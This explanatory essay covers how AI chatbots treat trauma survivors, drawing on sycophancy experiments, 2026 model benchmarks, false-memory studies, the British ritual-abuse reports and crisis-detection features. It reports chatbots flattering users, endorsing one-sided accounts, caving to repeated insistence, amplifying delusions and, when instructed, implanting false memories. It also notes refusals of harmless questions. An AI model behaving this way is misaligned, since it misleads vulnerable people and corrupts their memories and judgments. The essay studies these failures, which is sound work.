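| Participants | Task | Change in feeling "in the right" (95% interval) | Change in willingness to repair (95% interval) |
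|---|---|---|---|
| 804 | Imagined being in a conflict, read a warm or neutral reply | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| 801 | The same, with the reply described as coming from a person or an AI | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| 800 | Discussed a real conflict from their own life with a chatbot | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, as one would expect of people who remember what happened, but one point on a seven-point scale is still a large shift after one short chat. Participants also rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Many described the model as "objective" or "fair".

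None of these studies recruited trauma survivors, and the design makes the results hard to apply to them. There was no neutral group, so the difference between the endorsement and disapproval groups combines the effects of both. A disapproving chatbot may have made some people feel worse about themselves than they should.

The second is what counts as a good outcome. Apologising to a flatmate after an argument is usually healthy, but a woman whose husband hits her may already apologise every day, and an assistant that made her more willing to repair the relationship would not help her. Sycophancy in these experiments made people more convinced they were right, whereas someone who believes "it was my fault" thinks she was wrong.

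Cheng and colleagues define social sycophancy as affirming the user's actions and self-image. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user by disagreeing with the statement. A sycophantic assistant would therefore be more likely to reassure the survivor who blames herself for freezing than to agree with her, and that quick reassurance would happen to be correct. The assistant would be more dangerous if she said "no one can be trusted", because agreeing would also flatter her by presenting her as someone who sees people clearly.

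In the first experiment, people's judgments depended on whether the reply endorsed the behaviour. A warm, human-sounding reply shifted them no more than a neutral one with the same content. Training models to be warm may still be risky, since Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic also made them more likely to validate incorrect beliefs. A company can therefore make replies warm without making them dishonest, but should check whether training for warmth has also made them less honest.

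### Recent models

The most relevant test of late 2026 models, by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) in *FIGS*, scores sycophancy separately from what they call calibrated validation. A reply fails on sycophancy if, for example, it gives up a well-supported position under pressure or gives more praise or blame than the evidence supports. It fails on validation if it ignores or distorts what the user shared, or overrides the user's choices. Calling a user "traumatized" when she has only described frustration counts as distortion.

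A language model played users in 500 invented scenarios, each with five messages and five replies, and another model graded the conversations. Grok 4.6 was sycophantic in 26.2% of scenarios, the lowest share of the eight models tested, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share, at 64.4%. Coldness was rare in seven of the models, which failed on validation in 5.5% of scenarios or fewer, but Grok 4.6 failed in 26.4%.

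Pulipaka and colleagues then instructed the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply, to 7.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. But failures of validation rose from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini, from 0.9% to 15.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 1.8% to 12.8% for Claude Fable 5.1. This would serve a survivor poorly, since she would get correct information about freezing but no acknowledgment of her shame. A third instruction, which asked for both firmness and warmth, cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models that received it, with no rise in coldness. This shows that a model can do both, but the researchers wrote the instruction with their own scoring rules in mind, so it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

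These percentages come from deliberately hard scenarios and do not describe ordinary conversations. The team built each scenario twice and preferred the version on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. They did not test survivors or say that any scenario involved trauma. Still, models failed most often in conversations about family and friends, and 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, most commonly because the user had insisted without offering any new reason. A survivor who answers each reassurance with "no, it really was my fault" is applying that kind of pressure, and a single-message test would miss a model that gave in on her fourth attempt.

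Earlier tests sometimes treated validation itself as a fault. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark by Cheng's group, defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a person's "face", the self-image they want to present to others, and lists expressions of empathy as a possible sign. A response that included "your shame makes sense" might lose marks even if the next sentence disputed the harmful belief. Training an assistant to score well on such a measure could make it seem cold to survivors.

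Researchers may also not be testing what the public uses. Most of them send questions through an API, the connection that companies provide for software developers, instead of typing into the app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, compared both routes for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, using 57,000 replies. The apps were generally more sycophantic, with odds up to about 7.6 times as high. This may be because companies add their own instructions to the apps, often to make them warmer. The pattern did not hold everywhere, and in one test DeepSeek's app did much better than its API. Survivors mostly use the apps, so published rates of sycophancy may well be too low for them.

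### When the assistant hears one side

That DeepSeek result comes from a test that bears directly on abuse. Klem and Peters took 1,000 conflicts in which Reddit voters had sided with the writer. They gave each model the writer's version and the same story retold from the other person's perspective, and asked each time whether the narrator was at fault. DeepSeek found neither narrator at fault in 82.3% of the conflicts through its API, compared with 43% in its app. Sometimes neither person is to blame, and the test didn't let the models give that answer or explain their verdicts, but a verdict that depends on who is telling the story is of little use to either person.

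Some survivors ask chatbots to judge another person's behaviour. *The Intersection of ChatGPT and Reddit* (Ahuja, DeSena and Spiegel, 2024), a letter to a medical journal, describes a November 2023 post on r/NarcissisticAbuse, a forum for abuse survivors. The writer had pasted in messages from a former partner and asked ChatGPT to draft a reply to "my narcissistic ex". They had also asked it to analyse the messages for emotionally abusive tactics, and found the answers enormously validating. Many others commented that they kept ongoing chats with ChatGPT for affirmation and perspective. One described what ChatGPT might write when asked to answer as a narcissist would.

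Ahuja and colleagues welcome this. They cite research in which explaining an abusive partner as a narcissist helped women in counselling process what had happened, and they suggest that counsellors might recommend ChatGPT as short-term support. They mention racial bias and incorrect information as risks, but do not discuss that ChatGPT had heard from only one of the two people. A popular post is also evidence that the replies felt good, but not that they were right.

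The user in this case pasted messages, which are better evidence than a summary, and an assistant may notice a tactic in them that someone has lived with for too long to see. But the user chose which messages to paste and had already named the diagnosis in the request. Clinicians diagnose narcissistic personality disorder after a careful assessment, which nobody can do from an email. The label matters because someone who believes an ex has an unchangeable disorder may stop negotiating over the children, or repeat it to a judge who isn't persuaded.

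An assistant can help here without diagnosing anyone. Suppose a survivor receives an email that reads, "Take me to court and everyone will hear about your medication." An assistant can say that this is a threat, that it uses private medical information to keep her away from legal help, and that people who work with abuse victims recognise such threats as a means of control. These points rely on what the email says rather than on the sender's personality, so they would be equally true if he had a side of the story.

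The same restraint protects people, including survivors, from false accusations. A controlling man can paste in the furious messages his wife sent after he locked her out, without mentioning the lockout, and ask whether she is abusive. If the assistant says yes, he can show her the answer, and he may even believe it himself. Commenting only on the behaviour in the messages does not fully prevent this, since they may look bad on their own, but the assistant can at least ask what happened before she sent them.

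Advising a user to end a relationship goes further than labeling it. The advice may be right, and some people wait years to hear it. But the assistant does not know about the user's finances, children or visa status, and leaving can be dangerous. If the user is complaining about a tactless sister, advice to cut her off could also leave a survivor without one of the few people they still talk to. The assistant can help the user weigh staying against leaving and say clearly that violence is not acceptable, while leaving the decision to the user, who will live with the consequences.

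### How a belief can grow between user and chatbot

A single bad reply may not matter much. In a 2025 preprint, Dohnány and colleagues worry more about repetition. They call the process bidirectional belief amplification and its result an "echo chamber of one". The user expresses a belief, and the chatbot, which training has inclined towards agreement, supports it. The user takes this as confirmation from an outside source and expresses the belief more strongly. The chatbot then generates its next reply from a conversation that includes the stronger statement.

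Validation can reinforce a survivor's belief that no one can be trusted. Suppose she tells a chatbot that a friend didn't return her call, and it replies that she deserves people who show up for her. She then cancels on the friend. By the next week, she has another example of people letting her down, and the chatbot has a longer history of such examples to draw on. Because the chatbot always answers, she may come to think that it is the only one she can trust, which makes its agreement more persuasive.

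So far this is mostly theory. Dohnány and colleagues tested it by simulating 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But no humans took part, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to adopt one of six personalities, some of which were meant to reinforce paranoia. Two of the researchers also report similar patterns among patients with emerging psychosis or mania in their British clinics. It is unknown whether people with PTSD are equally susceptible.

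A conversation with a chatbot can also weaken a belief. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had about 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a model instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the change was still there two months later. Shame about an assault is very different from belief in a conspiracy theory, but the experiment suggests that whether a chatbot amplifies a belief depends on how a company builds and instructs it.

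### Survivors whom people have already disbelieved

A serious objection to questioning survivors' beliefs is that many survivors have already told someone and been disbelieved. Their families said they had misunderstood, and the police asked what they were wearing. To someone like the Finnish woman with the dismissive church deaconess, a reply that invites her to examine the evidence could sound like another dismissal. On this view, an assistant should simply believe her, because sometimes agreeing with a mistaken belief does less harm than telling her yet again that she is wrong.

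The objection is right about her account of what happened. Nobody goes to prison because an assistant took her word, so expressing doubt would gain almost nothing, and it could have the same effect as a friend blaming her. Therapists who use cognitive processing therapy don't begin by asking whether the assault took place either. They question the beliefs that the event seems to have taught the patient, and when she blames herself, this questioning works in her favour. The deaconess and the third reply to the woman who froze both disagreed with a survivor, but the deaconess took the husband's side.

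However, a survivor's account isn't always clearly separate from her conclusions. "He meant to hurt me" is partly a report of what she saw in his face and partly an inference. Pulipaka and colleagues would fail a model for calling a coworker's missed deadline deliberate without evidence, which is sensible at work. But it would be cruel for a model to apply the same standard to a rape survivor and tell her that her attacker's intentions remain unproven. A model should probably leave an inference alone unless something important depends on it. Separating what she saw from what she concluded may help if she is deciding whether to see him again or drafting a statement for the police, but not if she is only telling the assistant how it felt.

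A therapist has usually met a patient several times before questioning her beliefs, and can see how she reacts. An assistant in its first exchange with a survivor has neither advantage. If she says that no one can be trusted, the assistant should start by accepting the feeling and wait for her to show some interest in examining the belief, but it should not agree with it in the meantime. A friend who had been through the same thing could believe her whole story and still say, "I don't think everyone is like him." That might be easier to hear from someone who believes her than from someone who doesn't.

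### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI wanted them to be something like a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announces a version organised around five values. One is honesty, including about the model's uncertainty. Another is human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

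*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the OpenAI passage closest to the survivor's case, which describes two opposite errors. A model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may regret sending. The model can point this out and help the user think, but must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their actual decision. The Reddit user's reply to an ex is a similar but harder case. By this standard, the assistant should help write the reply, mention how the ex might use it, and not declare the relationship over on the user's behalf.

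Anthropic gives similar guidance in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, instructing Claude not to be sycophantic or tell even white lies. In one example, which resembles cognitive processing therapy, someone whose pet died of a treatable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not simply claim that nothing could have been done. It can answer compassionately and truthfully by saying that hindsight gives a clarity the owner did not have at the time, and that the grief reflects how much they cared. The example works less well for assault, where the survivor needs to hear that someone else was responsible and not only that she couldn't have known.

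Both documents state intentions. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, and so teach a model little about difficult cases. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI concedes its current models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Pulipaka and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra the month before the new version of the Model Spec appeared. Their 500 scenarios are fixed and public, so anyone can run the same conversations on the model's successors and see whether OpenAI's guidance has made a difference.

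## Can a chatbot change what a survivor remembers?

A chatbot that affirms a survivor's account can still change what they remember. People rebuild a memory each time they recall it, using what they took in at the time, what they already know and what they have heard since. A detail from a later conversation can become part of the memory, and the person may not be able to tell where it came from. Psychologists call this a source monitoring error.

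Leading questions can cause such errors because they carry information about the event. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. The estimates changed with the verb in the question, such as "bumped" or "collided". Karen Mitchell and Maria Zaragoza found in 1996 that repeating a false detail made people more likely to remember witnessing it. In a 2001 experiment, Zaragoza and colleagues pressed witnesses to make up answers about things they had not seen. The answers that the interviewer then confirmed were more likely to become false memories.

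A chatbot could combine all of this without anyone intending it. It might ask a survivor whether the man had been drinking, tell her that her answer fits a common pattern, save the detail, and mention it in another conversation the next week.

Police interviewers try to avoid suggesting details to a witness by starting with open questions such as "What happened next?" A question like "Did he lock the door?" suggests a locked door, which she may then absorb into her memory. Official guidance in England and Wales treats leading questions as a last resort. A frightened witness may leave out something important when asked open questions, but what she does say is more likely to come from her own memory.

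### The dispute over recovered memories

Changing a detail of a memory is much easier than creating a memory of abuse, and psychologists have argued since the 1990s about whether suggestion can create one. In the best-known experiments, researchers try to persuade adults, usually with a relative's help, that they got lost in a shopping centre as children. About 25% came to remember this in the original study and 35% in a 2023 replication. In 2017 Alan Scoboria and colleagues re-examined reports from 423 people in eight such studies and judged that 30.4% had formed a false memory. The figure rose to 46.1% when the experimenters used personal details, asked people to imagine the event and showed no photograph of it. A chatbot that remembers earlier chats also has many personal details to use, and it can prompt a user to imagine an event by saying "try to picture the room".

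The British Psychological Society's *False memories of childhood abuse* concludes more cautiously that researchers can implant such memories in a minority of people if they try hard enough. Unlike some of these researchers, therapists do not normally recruit relatives as false witnesses. The article also reports that no known experiment had implanted a memory of repeated events, which many survivors describe. The most relevant experiment would be unethical, so the limits of suggestion remain uncertain.

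There is also good evidence that people can fail to report real abuse many years later. In 1994 Linda Meyer Williams described interviews with 129 women whose childhood sexual abuse a hospital had recorded about 17 years earlier. In the interviews, 38% of the women did not mention the recorded incident. Some may have preferred not to tell an interviewer, and others had been very young when it happened. But many of the women who left it out described other abuse, so reluctance is unlikely to explain every case. Hanson (2025) attributes long gaps in memory to dissociation, in which a child mentally cuts off from an unbearable experience (*The reality of organised ritual abuse*). Sceptics doubt that anyone can completely repress a trauma. They prefer ordinary explanations, such as that the person didn't think about the abuse for years or didn't understand it at the time.

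According to the British Psychological Society's *Recovered and false memories*, research after the first wave of this dispute paid more attention to checking whether the event happened and whether the person had really forgotten it. In 2007 Elke Geraerts and colleagues looked for corroboration, such as another victim of the same abuser. They found it for 45% of people who had always remembered their abuse and 37% of those who had recalled it unexpectedly outside therapy, but for none of the 16 who had recovered the memory in therapy. The last group is small, and uncorroborated abuse may still have happened, but the pattern suggests that how a memory returns matters. A woman who remembers abuse on the bus and tells a chatbot that evening resembles the people who recalled it outside therapy. If the memory emerges after weeks of asking a chatbot why she feels anxious, her situation is closer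 to that of the people who recovered it in therapy.

An article in the Liverpool Post goes too far, given the experiments, when it describes those who call such adult memories unreliable as "largely discredited". But its concern that theories of false memory affect whether survivors seek justice is reasonable, because a defence lawyer can raise false memory even against someone who never forgot.

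### A witness interview by chatbot

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of a chatbot's effect on memory. In the study, 200 adults watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery and were randomly assigned to four groups of 50. Three groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One was about a camera outside the shop where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had come on foot. One group answered in a written survey, one to a chatbot with a fixed script, and one to a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on each answer. The fourth group went straight to the memory test. Everyone took that test the same day, and 194 people took it again a week later.

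| Group | False memories, same day | False memories, one week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of answers on the five misleading points, so 36.4% is not the proportion of people who formed a false memory. On the first day, the generative chatbot produced significantly more false memories than any other condition. A week later, it differed significantly only from the group with no questions. That group's errors had nearly doubled, perhaps because the first test also asked about a car and a tattoo.

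Chan and colleagues counted a false memory whenever someone answered above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so even a hesitant yes counted. Confidence in these memories averaged 1.02 out of 3 with the generative chatbot, compared with 0.475 when participants were asked no questions. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, and some may have deferred to it without remembering anything. Their answers were much the same a week later with no chatbot present, so deference is less likely to explain the whole effect.

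The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the wrong answers as right. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The experiment therefore tests what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to mislead. A general assistant has no such instruction, though sycophancy could lead it to confirm and embellish a user's guess.

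The rates are also hard to apply to trauma. The participants watched strangers on film, and people probably remember the central facts of their own assault more firmly than the colour of a robber's hoodie. But a survivor recalling an assault from thirty years ago may have far more gaps to fill and has no video to check.

In a 2025 follow-up, several of the same researchers had 180 people read an article and then, in some groups, discuss it with a chatbot. Discussing the article with a chatbot that introduced false details produced more false memories than reading a misleading summary. This supports the first result but is not an independent replication, and the material again had no personal meaning for the participants.

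The evidence from real conversations is about beliefs rather than memories. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. The conversations involved delusions, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary users. But the logs show that the feedback loop occurs outside simulations, and a user who treats a vague image as the start of a story could plausibly enter a similar loop.

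### The British reports of March 2026

In March 2026, news that ChatGPT was sending people to a British charity revived the dispute over recovered memories. The charity, the National Association for People Abused in Childhood (NAPAC), runs a helpline for adult survivors. Its chief executive, Gabrielle Shaw, described a sustained 18-month rise in reports involving ritual abuse. According to eWEEK's summary of an article in *The Guardian*, she added that in the previous six to twelve months some callers had said ChatGPT directed them to seek help after they used it for "therapy and exploration".

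In organised ritual abuse, a group uses rituals to control and terrify its victims, usually alongside sexual and physical abuse. The perpetrators may not believe in the supernatural. NAPAC received 36,700 calls over nine years, and 1,310 of them (3.6%, or about 12 a month) mentioned such abuse. No published count shows how many came through ChatGPT.

The nine-year total cannot show a recent rise either, because it is not broken down by year. An older NAPAC page reports that about 400 callers, or 3.5%, disclosed ritual or organised abuse between October 2019 and May 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it already mentions a general increase. By Shaw's account, the latest rise began at least six months before callers started to mention ChatGPT, although some may have used it earlier without saying so. Publicity may also have contributed. A Glasgow court gave seven people life sentences in 2025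 in a case with ritual elements, and NAPAC and the police published a major report on the subject that July.

Shaw's remark concerned how some callers had reached the helpline, but the coverage went further. NDTV's *ChatGPT Linked To Rise In Cases Of 'Satanic' Organised Ritual Abuse* described a rise in reports as a rise in cases. A social media post reproduced in IBTimes UK's *UK Police Warn of Rising 'Satanic' Ritual Abuse Reports* stated that ChatGPT "is driving the rise". A woman could truthfully tell NAPAC that ChatGPT had referred her whether she had always remembered her abuse and asked it for a phone number, or had described nightmares and been told they suggested a cult.

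NAPAC and the police mainly worry that professionals will dismiss genuine victims. Richard Fewkes directs the Hydrant Programme, the national police programme on child sexual abuse, which published the 2025 report with NAPAC. He said the ritual elements can sound "fantastical", which makes accounts easier to reject. NAPAC's *New Report and Guidance on Organised Ritual Abuse* asks professionals to take disclosures seriously and investigate promptly, and calls conspiracy fictions a distraction from the real crimes.

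Elly Hanson, the clinical psychologist who wrote that report, argues that convictions reflect only a small part of the abuse. At least 14 British cases have ended in convictions for child sexual abuse with widely acknowledged ritual elements. In the Glasgow case, the children confided in neighbours who had been making sure they were fed, and the court heard about people in devil masks. Prosecutors dropped the witchcraft charges, but Hanson says this was not because evidence had emerged against those charges. Barnardo's *Witchcraft, Spirit Possession and Ritualistic Abuse* (2026), a briefing from the children's charity, reports that police recorded only seven ritualistic crimes in a 2024 dataset of 4,450 group-based child sexual abuse offences. Hanson and the charity attribute the gap between calls and recorded crimes to under-recognition, but there would also be a gap if some of the calls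 were mistaken.

Sceptics recall the 1980s and 1990s, when accusations of satanic abuse spread through Britain and the United States. *Report dismisses Satanic child abuse as a myth*, a news story from the time, describes an official study by the anthropologist Jean La Fontaine. She found no evidence of satanic abuse in the cases she examined, and said that small children had offered "bits and pieces that were picked up by the adults". *Recovering memories*, by the psychologist Chris French, describes American defendants who spent years in prison before courts overturned their convictions, and a case in Hampstead, London, where two children accused their father of leading a cult. *The Hampstead cult that wasn't* (Hewson, 2015) quotes the High Court's finding that there was no such cult. The children's mother and her partner had forced them to make the story up, so the case is a warning about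 false allegations rather than false memories.

Sceptics also ask why there is so little physical evidence. Barrister Blogger's *Satanic Abuse* (2015), a reply from a maker of sceptical programmes on the subject, argues that the alleged practices "would have left plenty of tracks". This is a strong objection to stories of many murders over many years, but a weaker one to accounts of masks, threats and staged ceremonies, which leave little behind. *AI Therapy, the Return of Ritual Abuse Narratives*, from the pagan news site The Wild Hunt, adds that loose talk of witchcraft can bring suspicion on people whose religion has nothing to do with abuse.

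The two sides disagree less than they seem to. La Fontaine said that nobody can prove such abuse never happens, and Hanson accepts that some memories of killings could come from tricks, such as an abuser passing off a doll as a baby. *Investigator's Guide to Allegations of "Ritual" Child Abuse* (Lanning, 1992), written for the FBI, lists trickery, traumatic memory and overzealous interveners among the possible explanations for strange allegations, and allows that more than one may apply. An account can therefore be right about the abuse and wrong about some of its details. A chatbot that endorses or rejects the whole story makes it harder to find out which parts are true.

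### What a transcript could do to a criminal case

If a survivor reports to the police, her chats may become evidence about her memory as well as about the crime. The Crown Prosecution Service in England and Wales already has guidance on a similar problem, therapy before a trial. In the 2022 version, it tells professionals not to delay a victim's therapy because of a criminal case. Police may seek therapy notes if they are relevant to a reasonable line of inquiry, and prosecutors must give the defence any material that could help its case or weaken theirs. Earlier guidance was more restrictive and included warnings to therapists about leading questions and techniques such as hypnosis.

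The 2022 guidance concerns therapists and came out about six months before ChatGPT, but its reasoning should still reassure a survivor that seeking emotional support does not disqualify her as a witness. Unlike a therapist's notes, which usually summarise a session, a chat log preserves every question and answer in order.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she remembers being at a party and feeling sick. The chatbot asks whether more than one man was in the room, and she replies that there might have been. Six months later, her police statement describes two men. The defence can use the chat log to show the jury that the chatbot brought up the possibility of a second man before she did. Even if he was there, she has to explain why she had not mentioned him before. If she had mentioned him first, the log would help rebut a claim that the chatbot planted the memory.

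A survivor who is thinking of reporting would do well to keep the conversation and get legal advice before deleting anything. Deleting it could remove the best evidence that a detail came from her and not the chatbot, and the defence might suggest that she had something to hide.

### Supporting someone without filling the gaps

In *Shining a light on Organised Ritual Abuse* (Hanson and Brown, 2026), safeguarding specialist Jon Brown urges professionals to meet survivors with "open, informed belief." A chatbot can do this without adding to their account. If someone clearly remembers an assault, it has no reason to lecture them about false memories. It needs to be more careful when someone writes, "I keep getting flashes of a dark room and people chanting. Was I abused as a child?"

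Replying that these are typical signs of ritual abuse would supply the missing story. Telling her that it was probably a dream would also be a guess, and if she was abused it would repeat the disbelief that Hanson describes. A better reply might be:

> Those flashes sound frightening, and I'm taking them seriously. I can't tell from them what happened. I don't want to guess, because my guess could get mixed up with what you remember. You don't have to be certain to deserve support. Would you like to try something that might help you feel steadier now? I can also help you find a helpline or a therapist who won't push you for an answer.

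In its reply, the assistant repeats only what she wrote and asks only about the present. The message about the party involved a medical deadline, but childhood memories rarely do, so the assistant can leave the question open. It should not ask her to imagine the rest of the room, and it should not save "childhood ritual abuse" as a fact about her.

If a survivor wants to report something, she should first write down what she remembers in her own words, with the date and a note of anything she is unsure about. The assistant can explain how to do this, but it should not try to improve what she writes. Language models are good at turning fragments into smooth prose, but if "I think there was a door" becomes "he shut the door", the new version is worse evidence than her original notes.

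## What happens when a disclosure reveals danger?

Some disclosures reveal immediate danger and, unlike most memories of past abuse, cannot wait for a response. A survivor who confides only in a chatbot may tell no one else that she is suicidal or that her husband has threatened to kill her, and normally no person is there to act on the warning.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst. She had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and assumed job hunting was the cause. Nobody can tell whether she would have confided in a person without a chatbot, but her case shows that someone with caring relatives and a therapist can still disclose suicidal thoughts only to a chatbot.

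### What a trained person would do

A clinician who suspects suicidal thoughts asks about them directly, then about intent, any plan, earlier attempts and reasons for living. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no sign that asking gives people the idea. The answers matter because many survivors have wished for years not to wake up, without intending to act on it.

If the danger is not immediate, the clinician and patient write a safety plan, which lists the warning signs of a crisis, what has helped before, whom to contact and how to make the home safer. In 2018 Barbara Stanley and colleagues compared 1,640 suicidal patients from US veterans' emergency departments. About 3% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behaviour in the next six months, compared with about 5% of those who received usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at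 random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap. An assistant can help someone write a plan, but the treatment in the study also included the calls.

When a caller is still being abused, a helpline advocate first asks whether it is safe to talk, then whether the violence is getting worse, whether the partner has a weapon or has made death threats, and whether the caller is about to leave the partner. An assistant can ask the same questions, but it cannot hear the partner come home during the conversation.

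If a child disclosed abuse, a teacher or nurse would listen, avoid promising secrecy, ask no more than necessary and report it to child protection. Every US state requires certain professionals to report abuse, but this requirement does not apply to chatbots. Federal law requires online companies to report child sexual abuse images, child trafficking and grooming when they become aware of them, but it does not clearly cover a girl typing that her uncle hits her. In the Australian survey, more of the abused teenagers had told an AI than had told a professional. If a teenager told only the AI, nobody with a duty to report heard about it. The assistant should tell the child that it cannot stop the abuse but an adult can, and help the child choose an adult who is not close to the abuser.

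A flashback or an episode of dissociation is usually not an emergency, so a suicide helpline may be the wrong response. A therapist who noticed a fixed stare would stop discussing the trauma, say where they both are, and ask the patient to feel the floor under her feet. An assistant sees only text, so it can't tell whether a user who stops typing is dissociating or has just stepped away. If a user writes "I'm back there, I can smell him", it should use short sentences, give one simple instruction at a time and ask nothing about the assault. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model reply to a terrified user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply offers a five-step exercise with the senses and adds "You're not being judged." But it has several headed sections, and is far too long for someone who can barely focus on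 the screen.

### From detection to human help

OpenAI has published the most detail about its crisis process. The process starts with detection, which is hard because danger is rare among all the things people type. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be around 1.2 million people. The company warns that the estimate may change significantly as its methods improve.

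A hypothetical example shows the difficulty. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the people at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people:

correctly flagged: 0.95 × 1,500 = 1,425

wrongly flagged: 0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985

share of flagged users who are at risk: 1,425 / 11,410 ≈ 12.5%

Seven out of eight alarms would be false, even with a detector that sounds very accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases. A false alarm does little harm if it only puts a phone number on the screen, but it can do a great deal of harm if it sends a message to the user's husband.

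According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and direct them to help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company also began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which OpenAI said apply safety guidelines more consistently.

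ChatGPT can also involve a person the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults, which works as follows:

1. The user names one adult in the settings, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start the conversation herself.
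3. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation, if possible within an hour.
4. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting that they check in. It contains no details or transcript.

The design is thoughtful, particularly in warning the user and leaving out the transcript. But it only helps people who set it up in advance. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, adds that the setup may be challenging for someone already in crisis. The one-hour target also depends on staffing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing conversations.

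OpenAI refers some threats against other people to the police, but in August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, made an exception for suicidal users under 18. The company would try to reach their parents, and if it could not and harm was imminent, it would contact the authorities.

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether any concerned violence at home, or how many were mistakes. A Community Safety Report, due in 2027 according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), could provide this information. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence. This could stop a man from rehearsing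 an attack on his wife, but it could also cut off a survivor who is only describing a revenge fantasy.

Anthropic and Google have described simpler arrangements, with no mention of alerting a friend. In December 2025, Anthropic said that its Claude app uses a classifier to check for signs of suicide risk and displays a panel of local helplines, drawn from a network covering more than 170 countries. In April 2026, Google announced a panel for Gemini that offers one-tap access to a crisis line and stays available for the rest of the conversation.

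All these systems focus on suicide, self-harm and violence by the user. OpenAI's three categories of concern in October 2025 were psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI, none of which covers a woman whose partner will be violent when he gets home.

### What the tests found

Independent researchers at RAND, a US research institute, tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in a 2025 study led by Ryan McBain. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide by how risky a direct answer would be, and the team put each question to each assistant 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions in the highest-risk group. In the next-highest group, ChatGPT gave direct answers 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also often did not answer harmless questions, such as requests for statistics. The test used single questions with no surrounding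 conversation, so it could not show whether an assistant would detect that a person was in trouble.

OpenAI tested its updated GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The model behaved as intended in 91% of them, according to automated grading, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. But OpenAI also defined what counted as a good reply, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time across the mental health tests. A high score therefore means that the model follows OpenAI's guidance, and a reasonable psychiatrist might dispute that guidance.

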